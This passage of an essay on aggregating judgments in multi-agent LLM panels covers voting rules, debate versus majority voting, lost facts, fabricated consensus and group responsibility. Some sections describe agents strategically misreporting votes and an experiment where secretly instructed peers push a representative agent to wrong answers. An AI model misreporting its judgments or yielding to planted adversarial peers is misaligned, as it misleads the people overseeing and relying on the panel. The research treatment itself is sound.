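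The result also depends on how distance is measured. In *Iterative Judgment Aggregation*, Slavkovik and Jamroga (2018) describe a measure that puts two consistent sets one step apart if no other consistent set lies between them. Reviewer A can't accept that the data are anonymised without also accepting the release, so those two changes count as one step. Releasing the data is then one step from each reviewer's position, for a total distance of 3. Adopting any one reviewer's position gives a total of 4, because the other two are each two steps away. With this measure, the rule therefore selects release.

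Slavkovik and Jamroga also propose a procedure for reaching consensus by gradual revision. In each round, every agent moves one step if this brings it closer to the others. With the Hamming distance, the hospital's reviewers can't start revising, because no single consistent change brings any of them closer to the other two. With the measure based on compromises, all three switch to releasing the data in the first round, much as they could by deferring to the majority on every condition.

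### Choosing a member's set

A group can also choose only from the judgment sets that its members submitted, and adopt the one with the smallest total distance to the rest. At least one member held that conclusion and those reasons before the vote, so the members cannot all reject the result. The hospital could also name a condition that the group found unmet, which it could not do when it voted only on the release.

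The drawback is that the official reason for refusing would be an objection from only one reviewer, while the other two think the condition in question is met. All three sets tie, so the tie-breaker would determine which reviewer's objection is used.

The restriction can also exclude a better answer. Suppose three agents answer three unrelated questions and each gets a different one wrong. The majority is right on all three, with a total distance of 3 from the members' sets, but every member's own set contains an error and has a total distance of 4. With n members, the most representative member's total is never more than 2(n − 1)/n times the smallest possible total. This limit is 4/3 for three members, which the example reaches, and approaches 2 for large groups. It holds because the distance between two members can't exceed the sum of their distances to the set with the smallest total.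 The bound concerns only distance and doesn't account for evidence that members hold separately. In the server case, a group that must copy a member could never reach the 80% answer.

Designers of multi-agent debate can get a similar guarantee by having agents vote on whole judgment sets. Dietrich and List distinguish choosing the most common answer to each question from choosing the most common complete set, and only choosing a complete set is always consistent. This also works with the voting methods in *Voting or Consensus?*, in which agents rank the solutions, approve as many as they like or divide up to 25 points among them. If every solution on the ballot is one agent's full set of answers, the winner will be one agent's full set too. The release would not be on the hospital's ballot because no reviewer proposed it.

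### How members can manipulate the result

In Dietrich and List's definition, a member can manipulate a question if the group's answer differs from the member's own and the member can bring the group's answer closer by misreporting. Averaging allows this. If three experts estimate 100, 110 and 120, the average is 110, and the third expert can raise it to 120 by reporting 150. The median stays at 110 if the third expert reports any number above 110.

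Their Theorem 2 shows that a rule that works for every profile can prevent manipulation only if it meets issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity, the two conditions that seemed easiest to give up for the sake of consistency. Combining this with their impossibility theorem gives Theorem 3, which shows that when three or more questions are linked, no rule can prevent manipulation while also working for every profile, always giving consistent answers, treating members equally and being neutral between two camps. The hospital could still use a veto, which isn't neutral, or leave some questions unanswered.

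When the group votes on the conditions, a member can't bring the result on a condition closer to their own view by lying about it, but the lie can change the conclusion. Reviewer A could stop the release by falsely reporting that the consent doesn't cover the use, because Reviewer B honestly reports the same thing and the condition would then fail. In this case the lie would produce the decision that all three reviewers want, but the group's finding about consent would be false.

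The same lie has a different effect under the rules that refuse the release. Suppose the honest result is Reviewer C's set of answers, either because ties go to C or because the fixed order is release, anonymisation, consent, recipient. The group then finds the recipient unauthorised, which A thinks is wrong. If A denies consent as well as anonymisation, the fixed order, the closest-set rule and the rule that adopts the most representative member's set all return B's answers instead, so the group finds the recipient authorised.

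Dietrich and List point out that a member who has an opportunity to manipulate may not use it. The member must also know something about the others' judgments and care more about the result than about reporting truthfully. Multi-agent debate supplies the information, and the motive could come from training, an attacker who controls the agent, or an instruction to argue for one side.

### Ties and computing time

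Most of these procedures require little computation. Counting votes is easy, and finding the most representative member only requires comparing every pair of members. The closest-set rule can be much harder because the number of candidate sets doubles with every independent question. Three conditions allow 8 consistent sets, ten allow 1,024, and fifty allow more than a quadrillion. Slavkovik and Jamroga note that even checking whether a given set is among the winners is often intractable. A plain checklist has a shortcut. If every condition passes but the release doesn't, the program only has to compare releasing the data with failing the weakest condition. The computation becomes difficult when many questions constrain one another in complicated ways. This can also happen with a fixed order, because the program has to check whether each new answer fits the earlier ones.

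Ties are a more practical problem for small panels. Slavkovik and Jamroga say researchers have hardly studied how to break them when questions are linked. Breaking ties at random treats members equally but may give a different answer on a rerun, while always favouring the same agent gives that agent extra power.

| Procedure | Consistent? | Can every member reject the conclusion? | Effect of order or ties | Computation | Can members manipulate it? |
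|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the conditions | Yes, if any combination of findings is possible | Yes | Depends on which questions count as premises | Easy | The conclusion, but not the conditions |
| Vote on the conclusion | Yes, on one occasion | No | Ties only in even-sized groups | Easy | No |
| Fixed order | Yes | Yes | Order can decide the result | Usually easy | Yes |
| Unanimity, otherwise open | Yes, but incomplete | No | None | Easy | No |
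| Closest consistent set | Yes | Not on a plain checklist, but otherwise possible | Ties are common in small groups | Can be very hard | Yes |
| Most representative member | Yes | No | Ties are common in small groups | Easy | Yes |

### Which vote finds the truth more often?

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, ask whether a group is better at finding the truth when it votes on the premises or on the conclusion. In an earlier chapter, *Democracy and Argument*, Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004) use Condorcet's jury theorem to show that the answer depends on the aim. Voting on the premises is clearly better at reaching the truth for the right reasons, meaning without a mistake on the way. If only the conclusion matters, voting on the premises is still usually better, but voting on the conclusion is more reliable in some cases.

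Suppose each of the three hospital reviewers judges each condition correctly 70% of the time, with all errors independent. A majority is right about a given condition 78.4% of the time, and about all three 0.784³ = 48.2% of the time. When reviewers vote on the release instead, each supports it only after accepting all three conditions. If all three hold, a reviewer supports the release 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, and at least two of the three reviewers support it 27.2% of the time. Similar calculations give the other figures.

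| Conditions that really hold | Vote on conditions: right decision | Vote on conditions: right decision and right findings | Vote on release: right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 48.2% | 48.2% | 27.2% |
| Two | 86.7% | 48.2% | 94.2% |
| One | 96.3% | 48.2% | 98.9% |
| None | 99.0% | 48.2% | 99.8% |

The gap between the two middle columns consists of refusals that were right for the wrong reasons. For example, the consent may not cover the use, but the group decides that it does and refuses because it wrongly thinks the data aren't anonymised. The patients are protected this time, but the hospital might fix the anonymisation and then release the data without proper consent.

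Voting on the conditions approves more of the justified releases but also more of the unjustified ones, so which procedure is right more often depends on the mix of requests. If every unjustified request fails exactly one condition, voting on the conditions makes more correct decisions as long as more than about 26% of requests deserve approval. If each condition instead holds half the time, independently, only 12.5% of requests deserve approval, and voting on the release is right more often, at 88.3% against 87.0%. But refusing every request would be right 87.5% of the time in that case, so overall accuracy is a poor way to choose between the procedures here. The hospital probably cares more about how often data is released when one condition fails, which is 13.3% of the time with voting on the conditions and 5.8% with voting on the release.

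If reviewers' errors are independent, the accuracy of voting on the conditions approaches 100% as the panel grows, whereas a large panel voting on the release would refuse nearly every justified request, because each reviewer accepts such a request only 34.3% of the time. Panels of similar models would gain much less from adding members, since their errors overlap.

### Should agents discuss before they vote?

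A group can apply any of these procedures to its members' answers either before or after they discuss them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that discussion alone doesn't make the average agent more likely to be right.

In one model of debate, each agent keeps a score for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total score. The agent then reads the whole group's answers, including its own, and adds one point to an answer's score each time that answer appears. Suppose five identical agents each start with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of their five answers are right, which gives each agent 6 points out of 10 for the right answer, still 60%. Some debates move towards the truth and others away from it, but the expected probability of being right stays the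 same, a property that makes the process a martingale. The result requires that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent is.

Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If they instead talk until they all agree, and their average accuracy doesn't change, the joint answer is right only 60% of the time. This is a reason to vote before discussing, since discussion would have removed the independence that made the majority more accurate than a single agent.

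Choi and colleagues had five agents answer seven sets of questions, and compared nine versions of debate with a plain majority vote on the agents' first answers.

| Model | One agent | Best version of debate | Majority vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The Qwen result depends on one task, arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and this version of debate 76%. On the other six tasks, debate was slightly ahead, 73.4% to 73.2%. With Llama, voting was ahead even without arithmetic.

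When the program froze every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, the debates' average accuracy reached 82–84%, but a real system doesn't know which answers are correct. Two practical substitutes relied on the majority answer instead. In one, agents kept an answer that matched the majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. These raised accuracy in Qwen's debates to about 76% at best, just below the plain vote.

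### What the neutral model leaves out

Researchers have since mostly accepted the theorem but questioned whether its assumptions describe real agents. In the model, an answer gains influence only through repetition, so a good argument counts for no more than a bad one. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents report their confidence, peers give confident answers more weight, and confidence is higher when an answer is right. Making the agents more diverse improves the starting point without changing the effect of discussion. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) produces an upward drift in the expected belief by training agents to criticise what they have read before they update. Hu and colleagues treat debate as inference about a hidden concept behind the question, and identify conditions under which discussion beats a majority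 vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares this rival theory with the neutral model.

The condition about peers fails when agents differ in ability. When Ruan and colleagues had models exchange answers on competition mathematics, a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 3% to 54%, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 70% to 72%. An operator who knew which model was stronger could have used only that one.

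Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, separate the ways in which debate can gain or lose against a vote on the first answers:

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the vote is wrong, and R is the fraction of those on which debate leads to the right answer. N is the share on which no agent starts with the right answer, and I is the fraction of those on which debate still leads to it. V is the share on which the vote is right, and L is the fraction of those on which debate leads to a wrong answer.

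In one of their tests, four agents built on Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions. The first vote was right on 72.3% of them, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%, so H was 11.7%. After five rounds and a final judging step, the group was right on 76.3%, a gain of four points. But the share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer had also fallen to 76.3%, so the agents had lost correct minority answers that a later vote could not recover.

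Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the judging step alone explained the gains. Across several groups and sets of questions, judging brought accuracy to 76.5% when applied to the first answers and 78.5% after three rounds of discussion, so discussion added about two points. Another of their tests gives more direct evidence against the neutral model, showing that agents responded to the content of an argument as well as to how many peers agreed. They removed every stated answer from agents' reasoning, and correct reasoning still moved a reader further towards the right answer than equally long incorrect reasoning did, with both models and on both sets of questions.

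Debate still has a modest practical advantage over voting. With the same computing budget, ordinary debate among Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8%, against 71.6% for a vote over twenty separate answers. Without one set of 60 questions on morality, that lead falls from 3.2 points to 0.8. On one set of mathematics problems, all four groups built on another model did worse after debate than in their first vote.

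Model size may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In legal reasoning tasks, *L-MAD* (2026) found that requiring consensus generally beat voting for models with 30 billion or more parameters, but voting was much better for models with 8 billion. The smaller models tended to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was wrong. But Choi and colleagues found that voting did as well as debate for a model with 32 billion parameters.

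Voting before discussion takes almost no extra work and preserves minority answers that discussion might erase. Discussion seems worth adding when agents hold different information or can recognise a correct argument. It then needs a stopping rule. Ruan and colleagues' procedure stops only when enough agents support an answer and that support lasts, because a majority in one round can disappear in the next.

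### When nobody specifies a rule

If the designer doesn't choose an aggregation rule, the agent that writes the joint answer effectively chooses one. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested three models in this position. Two users rated five options, and the model had to recommend one. In the main cases, one option had the highest combined rating and a different option had the highest minimum rating. In one example, the users gave option C ratings of 1 and 9 and option D ratings of 4 and 4. C has the higher total, but D leaves neither user very dissatisfied.

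When not told which rule to use, the models recommended a single option in 93–98% of these cases, usually without asking how to weigh the users' wishes. The table shows how often they recommended the option with the highest total, for invented ratings and real film ratings.

| Model | Invented ratings | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% |
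| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% |

Nearly all the other recommendations matched the option with the highest minimum. But a match doesn't show that a model followed that rule. Repeating an identical prompt also changed the recommendation in 8% of cases for GPT, 20% for Claude and 10% for Qwen.

When Du told the models which rule to apply, they chose the right option in all 1,500 trials. When the users kept the choice of rule, the models almost never committed to an option. They explained which approach led to which option and asked the users to choose. When the users told the model to choose a reasonable method, it always committed, but the models still favoured different options. Du's cases involve two people's preferences rather than a panel's judgments, but they suggest that asking an agent to "combine the views fairly" doesn't settle which rule it will use. A designer can avoid this by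 naming the rule or having ordinary software apply it.

### Outvoting the judge who sees a conflict

A clearly specified majority vote can still discard the answer that matters. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied panels of three language models that checked factual claims against evidence. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen). The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N95 use by patients with lung disease. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

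On 150 claims whose evidence the dataset labels as conflicting, the panel returned "supported" or "refuted" 28 times. Xu had a record of all three votes for 27 of these. The judges were unanimous in 14 cases, and in the other 13 two judges outvoted one that had declined to take a side. Nearly half of these errors therefore came from the voting rule. The labels are uncertain because nobody has independently validated the dataset's "conflicting" category.

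In a majority vote, two judges who take the same side outvote a third who answers "the evidence conflicts", even if the third noticed something they missed. Xu tried a rule under which a single vote for "conflicting" stops the panel from taking a side. One-sided verdicts on the claims with conflicting evidence fell from 28 to 15, but accuracy on claims with clearly one-sided evidence also fell, from 78% to 67%, because judges sometimes see a conflict that isn't there.

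## Tracing a conclusion to its sources, and who can be said to hold it

Xu could attribute 13 one-sided verdicts to the voting rule only because the records showed how each judge voted. The record for another case was incomplete, so nobody can tell whether a judge objected. Votes are one of four things a supervisor may want to trace, and a log that covers one may not cover the others.

| What to trace | What a supervisor wants to know | What a complete log can leave out |
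|---|---|---|
| Facts | Which member supplied each fact? | Where the member got it, and whether the conclusion took it into account |
| Reasons | What led each member to its answer? | Whether the stated reasons produced the answer |
| Influence | Whose message changed whose answer? | Whether the agent would have changed its answer anyway |
| Votes | What did each member answer, and how did the rule count it? | Views on questions that nobody put to a vote, such as whether the hospital should release the data |

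### Which facts survive a discussion

*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracks facts through group discussions. GPT-5 broke the background to a yes-or-no question into short factual statements and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model. After each of three rounds, a language model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

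The questions came from 710 personal disputes on Reddit and 1,044 news stories. The table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned when every agent could read all the others.

| Model | Disputes, round 1 | Disputes, round 3 | News, round 1 | News, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 47% | 66% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 | 93% | 77% | 85% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 95% | 78% | 92% | 72% |

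Groups with other communication structures did about as badly or worse, with losses of up to 72%. Most of the loss seems to come from interaction. GPT-4.1 agents that wrote three rounds on the news stories without reading what the others wrote lost 19.2% of the critical facts, while those in full discussion lost 67.8%.

A "lost" fact is one that no agent mentions in that round. A supervisor could still find it in an earlier message in the complete log, but an agent that writes the answer from the last round alone could not. Some omissions are harmless, as Wan and colleagues accept, because any summary leaves things out, but many probably aren't. GPT-5 judged what the surviving facts would lead a reader to believe and found the result misleading in 64.5% of the disputes and 58.4% of the news stories. A conclusion can therefore rest on true facts, each traceable to a member, and still mislead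 because other facts are missing.

Wan and colleagues also had groups discuss disputes that a single model had judged correctly when it had all the facts. The groups' final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of these disputes. Wan and colleagues attribute the errors to lost facts, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. They selected cases the single model had got right, so any second attempt, even with all the facts, could only match that record or do worse.

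The groups' majority answers also tended to match what the base model said when asked directly. They matched 72–76% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 59–71% for Gemini, compared with about half the time for two unrelated answers to a yes-or-no question. Since agents started from assigned positions, this suggests that discussion partly returns them to the answer their model already favours. A supervisor who traced the conclusion through the messages would find arguments for it, but the model might have given the same answer without them.

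Telling agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreement but did little to preserve facts. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of critical facts on the news stories, compared with 35.7% for groups of different GPT versions. This is weak evidence that variety helps, because Gemini alone and Qwen alone kept more than the mixed groups did.

### Who moved whom

Influence is harder to trace than facts. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, estimate it from the transcript. They credit an agent whenever another agent moves closer to the first agent's previous position, and give more credit if the agent that moved justifies its new position well.

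Suppose agents A, B and C stand at 2, 1 and −1 on a scale from −2 to 2, and C moves to 1. The method credits both A and B, since C is now closer to each. It would do so even if C had read only B's message, or would have moved anyway after rereading the question. The second case is a real possibility, since Shu's judges mostly converged when asked to look again without seeing any peers.

An experiment can separate these cases. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compares debates among three copies of a model with runs in which the same agents reconsidered the same questions equally often without seeing one another. The study used three small open models and 2,400 questions. To find out when an agent changed its mind, the researchers made it answer right after it read the round's message, before it wrote any reasoning. The table shows how often this forced answer already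 matched the new answer the agent went on to give.

| Model | After reading peers | Reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

So in about half or more of these changes, the agent had reached its new answer before it wrote any reasons for it. Those reasons may still accurately explain the change, because the agent had already read its peers' arguments. But in the transcript they look like steps towards the answer, which they probably weren't in these cases.

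Batra and colleagues then removed parts of the peers' messages to see which parts mattered. In Qwen, a message with only the peer's answer multiplied the odds that the agent would give that answer rather than its own by about 1.8, while a message with only the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. Agents therefore respond to the reasons they read, even if their own written reasons come too late to explain the change.

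The stated source also affected the agents' answers. When the researchers relabelled a peer's text as the agent's own earlier response, without changing a word, the odds of the agent giving the answer it supported rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. A good track record swayed all three models more than the title of professor did, and a professor with a poor record persuaded them less than a peer with no description.

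Debate also made the final votes less independent. After twelve rounds on questions that had first divided them, three agents' votes were equivalent to only 1.02–1.07 independent votes, although a tally would still list three supporters. When the agents reconsidered alone, the figure was 1.70–2.10. Where a two-to-one split became unanimous, the group adopted the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time. In the remaining cases it adopted either the dissenter's answer or one that nobody had given at first, but Batra and colleagues don't report how often each happened.

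Finding a mistake in the transcript may not explain a wrong conclusion. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified the errors in 3,211 failed debates and in 500 that ended correctly. Of the correct debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. The largest difference was that agents kept a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failed debates, compared with 8% of the correct ones. Someone who reads only a failed debate will almost always find an error to blame, but it may be one that successful groups make just as often.

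### The agent that writes the answer

A final writer can introduce a new position after the other agents have finished, and its instructions may invite this. *Reasoning Consensus* tests one merging prompt that tells the writer not to simply repeat the answers it receives and allows it to reach a better answer from the reasoning behind them. Suppose one agent wants to spend a whole flood budget on a barrier and another wants to spend it all on evacuation. A writer that looks for common ground may recommend splitting the money equally. Neither agent proposed that, and both may reject it because a half-built barrier would not hold back the water.

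The merging prompt in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) does the opposite. It has the writer use only information that the candidate answers state explicitly, and omit or mark as uncertain any disagreement it can't resolve. This makes an invented compromise less likely, but if the writer omits a disagreement, the user can't tell there was one.

In *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) simulated a crisis committee with a fixed budget and had a second model check each sentence of the writer's summary against the debate record. On average, the record supported only 29% of sentences when conflict was high and 18% when it was low. The researchers had pressed the writer to find a consensus and given it no way to report that there was none, so a writer with freer instructions might do better.

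The researchers then added a gate that publishes a summary only if the record supports at least 95% of its sentences. The writer gets a limited number of attempts to repair a summary that falls short. If those attempts fail, the system instead publishes a report of the unresolved claims and the conflicting sources. It did so in 75% of high-conflict sessions and 60% of low-conflict ones. Results depended heavily on which model did the checking. The writer's own model wrongly approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. A stronger model used as the checker also produced the scores by which the researchers judged the gate, so they still need an independent measure.

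In a small study with 33 participants, most found the ungated summary more fluent. But in a scenario where no compromise was possible, participants trusted the report of disagreement more (3.27 against 2.45 on a five-point scale).

Checking each sentence separately has the same weakness as voting on each question separately. A writer for the hospital could report the majority finding on each condition, and the record would support every sentence. The writer could then apply the hospital's rule and recommend release, which every reviewer opposes. To catch this, the record must contain each reviewer's answer on the release, and the checker must compare the recommendation with those answers.

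A writer's explanation of its choice can also be wrong even when the choice is right. In an example from *The Interaction Tax* (2026), a writer choosing among several models' solutions to a mathematical problem correctly picked one that scored 0.710 over one that scored 0, but gave a false mathematical argument for its choice. Merging also reduces quality. In the experiment in *When Agents Disagree* (2026), merged answers lost to a single model's answer 82% of the time, possibly because blending the candidates discards what made the best one good.

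Other agents can also push the writer into an answer it would reject alone. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had a representative agent read the opinions of five peers and choose the final answer. The researchers secretly told some peers to argue for a particular wrong option. The table shows the representative's accuracy on questions about race and ethnicity where the context was too vague to support any answer but "unknown".

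| Misleading peers out of five | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 14B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 96.3% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 96.1% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 94.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 71.8% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 23.7% | 21.3% | 27.8% |

Alone, GPT-4o answered 98.2% of these questions correctly. Its accuracy fell sharply when misleading peers were in the majority, and o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, was no more resistant to them. Part of the drop comes from the instructions, which told the representative to choose an answer based on the other agents' responses. The experiment shows that an agent speaking for a group may return an answer it would not have given on its own. It can't show how often a representative invents a position, because it tested older models choosing among fixed options.

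Pressure came from the length of a peer's argument as well as from the number of peers. On questions whose context did settle the answer, a single misleading peer lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy by about 10 points when it argued its case in three paragraphs instead of one sentence.

### Records that keep sources and objections

One remedy is to pass each claim on with its source. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) sent claims along a chain of five agents, each of which summarised the claim for the next. The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted these claims. With plain text and the same model at every stage, 62.7% of claims still had their original meaning at the end. When a chain mixed five different models, 31.3% did.

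Cao and Dou then gave each agent a structured record of the claim, its source, evidence and history, and whether anything supported it. In chains of a single model, 97.0% of claims now kept their meaning. The agents reproduced the record correctly 84–94% of the time, depending on the stage. Part of the benefit may come from the format, since an agent filling in a field marked "claim" has less reason to rephrase the claim than one asked for a summary. The record helps a later agent see that nobody has verified a claim, but it does not make the claim true.

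*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a more detailed record for joint statements by people and AI systems. For every clause, the system would store the contributions behind it and a weight for each. The weights would depend partly on knockout tests, which remove a contribution and check whether the clause changes. These tests would measure influence rather than just similarity of wording, but the system would have to run again for every contribution tested.

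A record can keep disagreement as well as sources. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) tested a design in which four agents with different roles label each contribution as one of 14 kinds of move, such as a proposal, a challenge or a revision of the agent's own view. Every session ends with a document that gives the chosen option, the unanswered objections, a minority report and the conditions under which the group should reopen the decision. A language model scored the results from 1 to 10.

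| | Labelled deliberation | Free debate | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, all 45 tasks | 8.24 | 7.75 | 8.84 |
| Quality, tasks that split the facts among perspectives | 9.56 | 9.03 | 9.25 |
| Quality, routine tasks | 5.39 | 8.58 | 7.88 |
| Outputs with a minority report | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Objections listed per task | 3.8 | 1.1 | 7.3 |

The design beat free debate on non-routine tasks and did best where the agents had to combine scattered information. But it used about 62 times as much text as a single agent, which scored higher overall and listed more objections. The 98% figure mainly shows that the system filled in a section its format requires. Prakash doesn't report whether the minority reports match what the dissenting agents would say in private, and the agents may have softened their objections before anyone wrote them down. Removing the labels made no detectable difference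 to quality.

According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, sources are usually the first thing to disappear when a system condenses its records. A log that nobody can alter would preserve them, but it makes it hard to honour a request to delete personal data. The hospital would have to reconcile keeping sources with deleting personal data, because the most useful evidence against releasing the file might be the patients' names in it.

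### Can a group hold a view that its members reject?

Even a perfect record does not settle whether anyone holds the conclusion. If the hospital's system releases the data, it is natural to say that "the panel decided the release was acceptable". Philosophers disagree about whether such a sentence can be true when no member of the panel accepts the conclusion.

On the simplest account, a group can't hold a conclusion that no member endorses. Anthony Quinton argued in *Social Objects* (1976) that attributing a belief to a group is an indirect way of attributing it to all or most of its members. The hospital's panel would then believe that the release is wrong, whatever the system did. This view doesn't easily account for groups that share members. Margaret Gilbert, in *On Social Facts* (1989), imagines a college whose food committee and library committee consist of the same people. The food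 committee may have a view about the starch in college meals while the library committee has none. Similarly, three copies of one model could serve on both a panel for code and a panel for patient data, and what they would say about patient data would not automatically be the code panel's view.

Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. Each member openly shows that it is ready to be committed with the others, and all of them know this. No member can then withdraw alone, and the rest may object if one of them contradicts the group's view without making clear that it is speaking personally. None of them has to believe the view privately, so Harvey's family could hold, as a family, that going to Abilene was a good idea.

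K. Brad Wray replied in *Collective Belief and Acceptance* (2001) that this describes acceptance, not belief. People can decide to accept a claim as a basis for action, but they can't decide to believe it.

Gilbert's conditions are demanding for AI agents in a different way. The hospital's reviewers never learn what conclusion the program will derive from their votes, so they have not openly committed themselves to that conclusion. Agents in a debate do tell each other they agree, but an agent that keeps no memory after the session can't later honour a commitment or answer for breaking it.

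In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit ask what a group must do to be an agent, rather than what its members have undertaken. On their account, an agent represents the world, has goals, and uses its representations to pursue them. A group that acts over time needs reasonably consistent views to do this. Since majority voting on each question can't guarantee consistency, a group that achieves it by some other rule must sometimes hold a view that most or all of its members reject. Its view on a question then depends on the rule and on the members' judgments on all the questions, so nobody can infer it from their views on that question alone. List and Pettit conclude that we need to attribute attitudes to the group itself to explain and predict what it does. They don't posit a group mind over and above the members, because the members' attitudes and the group's organisation still determine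 everything the group thinks.

This argument is strongest for a group that lasts. A panel that reviews requests for years, keeps its past findings and revises them when they conflict has something like a point of view. When three agents vote once and disband, the group has no such point of view, and "the panel decided" seems to mean only that the voting rule produced a result.

Jennifer Lackey objects in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) that accounts like Gilbert's make it too easy for a group to believe what suits it. Suppose a tobacco company's directors all know that smoking is dangerous but, for the sake of profit, jointly commit the company to the view that it is safe. If that commitment counted as the company's belief, the company would not be lying when it told customers that smoking is safe. Rules that derive a group's conclusions from premises raise a similar worry, because whoever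 chooses the premises can sometimes choose the group's view.

On Lackey's alternative, a group believes a claim only if a significant share of the members who matter to the decision believe it and their grounds, taken together, are not seriously incoherent. No reviewer thinks the hospital should release the data, so on this account the panel doesn't think so either. It may even believe the opposite, because the reviewers' three grounds for refusing are different but could all be true together.

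Lackey's account is about people, so applying it to agents means replacing belief with endorsement. A supervisor can still use it as a check by asking each agent in private whether it endorses the conclusion and on what grounds. The check is limited because an agent may give one answer while its internal activity carries traces of another. Groups that adopt the judgment set of their most representative member should pass this check more easily than most.

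List and Pettit's account and Lackey's can both be right, but about different questions. An operator who wants to predict what a long-running panel will do next should look at the panel's record and its rule. A patient who asks whether anyone thought the release was acceptable is asking about the members, and none of them thought so.

### Who is responsible?

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares companies with AI systems. Both can pursue goals and affect people without being human, and both raise the question of whether they can be responsible for what they do. A panel of AI agents combines the two cases, because it is a group whose members are AI systems.

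The worry is that nobody may be responsible for what such a panel does. Andreas Matthias (2004) called this a responsibility gap, in an article about machines whose makers can't predict what they will learn to do. For the hospital, the argument would run as follows:

1. The release wrongs the patients, so somebody ought to be responsible for it.
2. An agent is responsible for a decision only if it could judge whether the decision was right and had control over it.
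3. No reviewer is responsible, because each opposed the release and none controlled the result.
4. The panel isn't responsible, because it can't make moral judgments.
5. No human is responsible, because no human saw the request or could have predicted the decision.
6. Therefore nobody is responsible.

The second premise resembles the conditions List and Pettit set for groups. They think a well-organised company can meet them, since it can consider moral questions and control what its staff do in its name. They would therefore reject the equivalent of the fourth premise for many human groups. List tentatively extends this view to AI systems built to reason about right and wrong, but a program that counts votes on three conditions is not such a system. The third premise is easier to accept for AI reviewers than for people, who could at least have protested when they saw the outcome the rule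 would produce.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Someone chose to have the reviewers vote on the conditions, to derive the release from the results, and to let the program send the data without asking the reviewers about the release itself. That person may have been unable to predict this particular decision, but the kind of failure was predictable, especially with a long checklist. Asking each reviewer that one additional question would have prevented it. We hold people responsible for foreseeable failures of other machines without requiring them to foresee exactly when those failures will happen.

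This reply is weaker when the operator couldn't have known how the group combines its answers. A final writer may follow no stable rule, and the company that trained it, the firm that built the panel and the hospital that bought it may each have made only part of the choice. Even then, the operator decided to act on the writer's answer without a check. The remaining problem seems to be mostly how to divide responsibility among several parties. There would be a true gap in responsibility only if each of them had taken reasonable care.

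There is also a reason not to excuse operators too easily. In *Responsibility Incorporated*, Pettit (2007) discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts found no individual whose fault seemed to match the harm. Pettit argues that holding only individuals responsible gives people an incentive to organise themselves so that no individual is clearly at fault. An operator who could avoid blame by replacing one agent with a panel would have the same incentive.

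List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or if some person or company has agreed in advance to accept liability. For an AI panel, the second option is the practical one, since the panel has no money to pay compensation and may not exist by the time a patient complains. Under that option, the record should also include who chose any fallback rule. Prakash's closing document notes whether such a rule forced the decision, but not who chose it.

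## What this means for oversight by debate

Anyone who accepts liability for an AI system's decisions needs a way to check them, including decisions too complicated for a person to judge unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI system look for the flaws. The game runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
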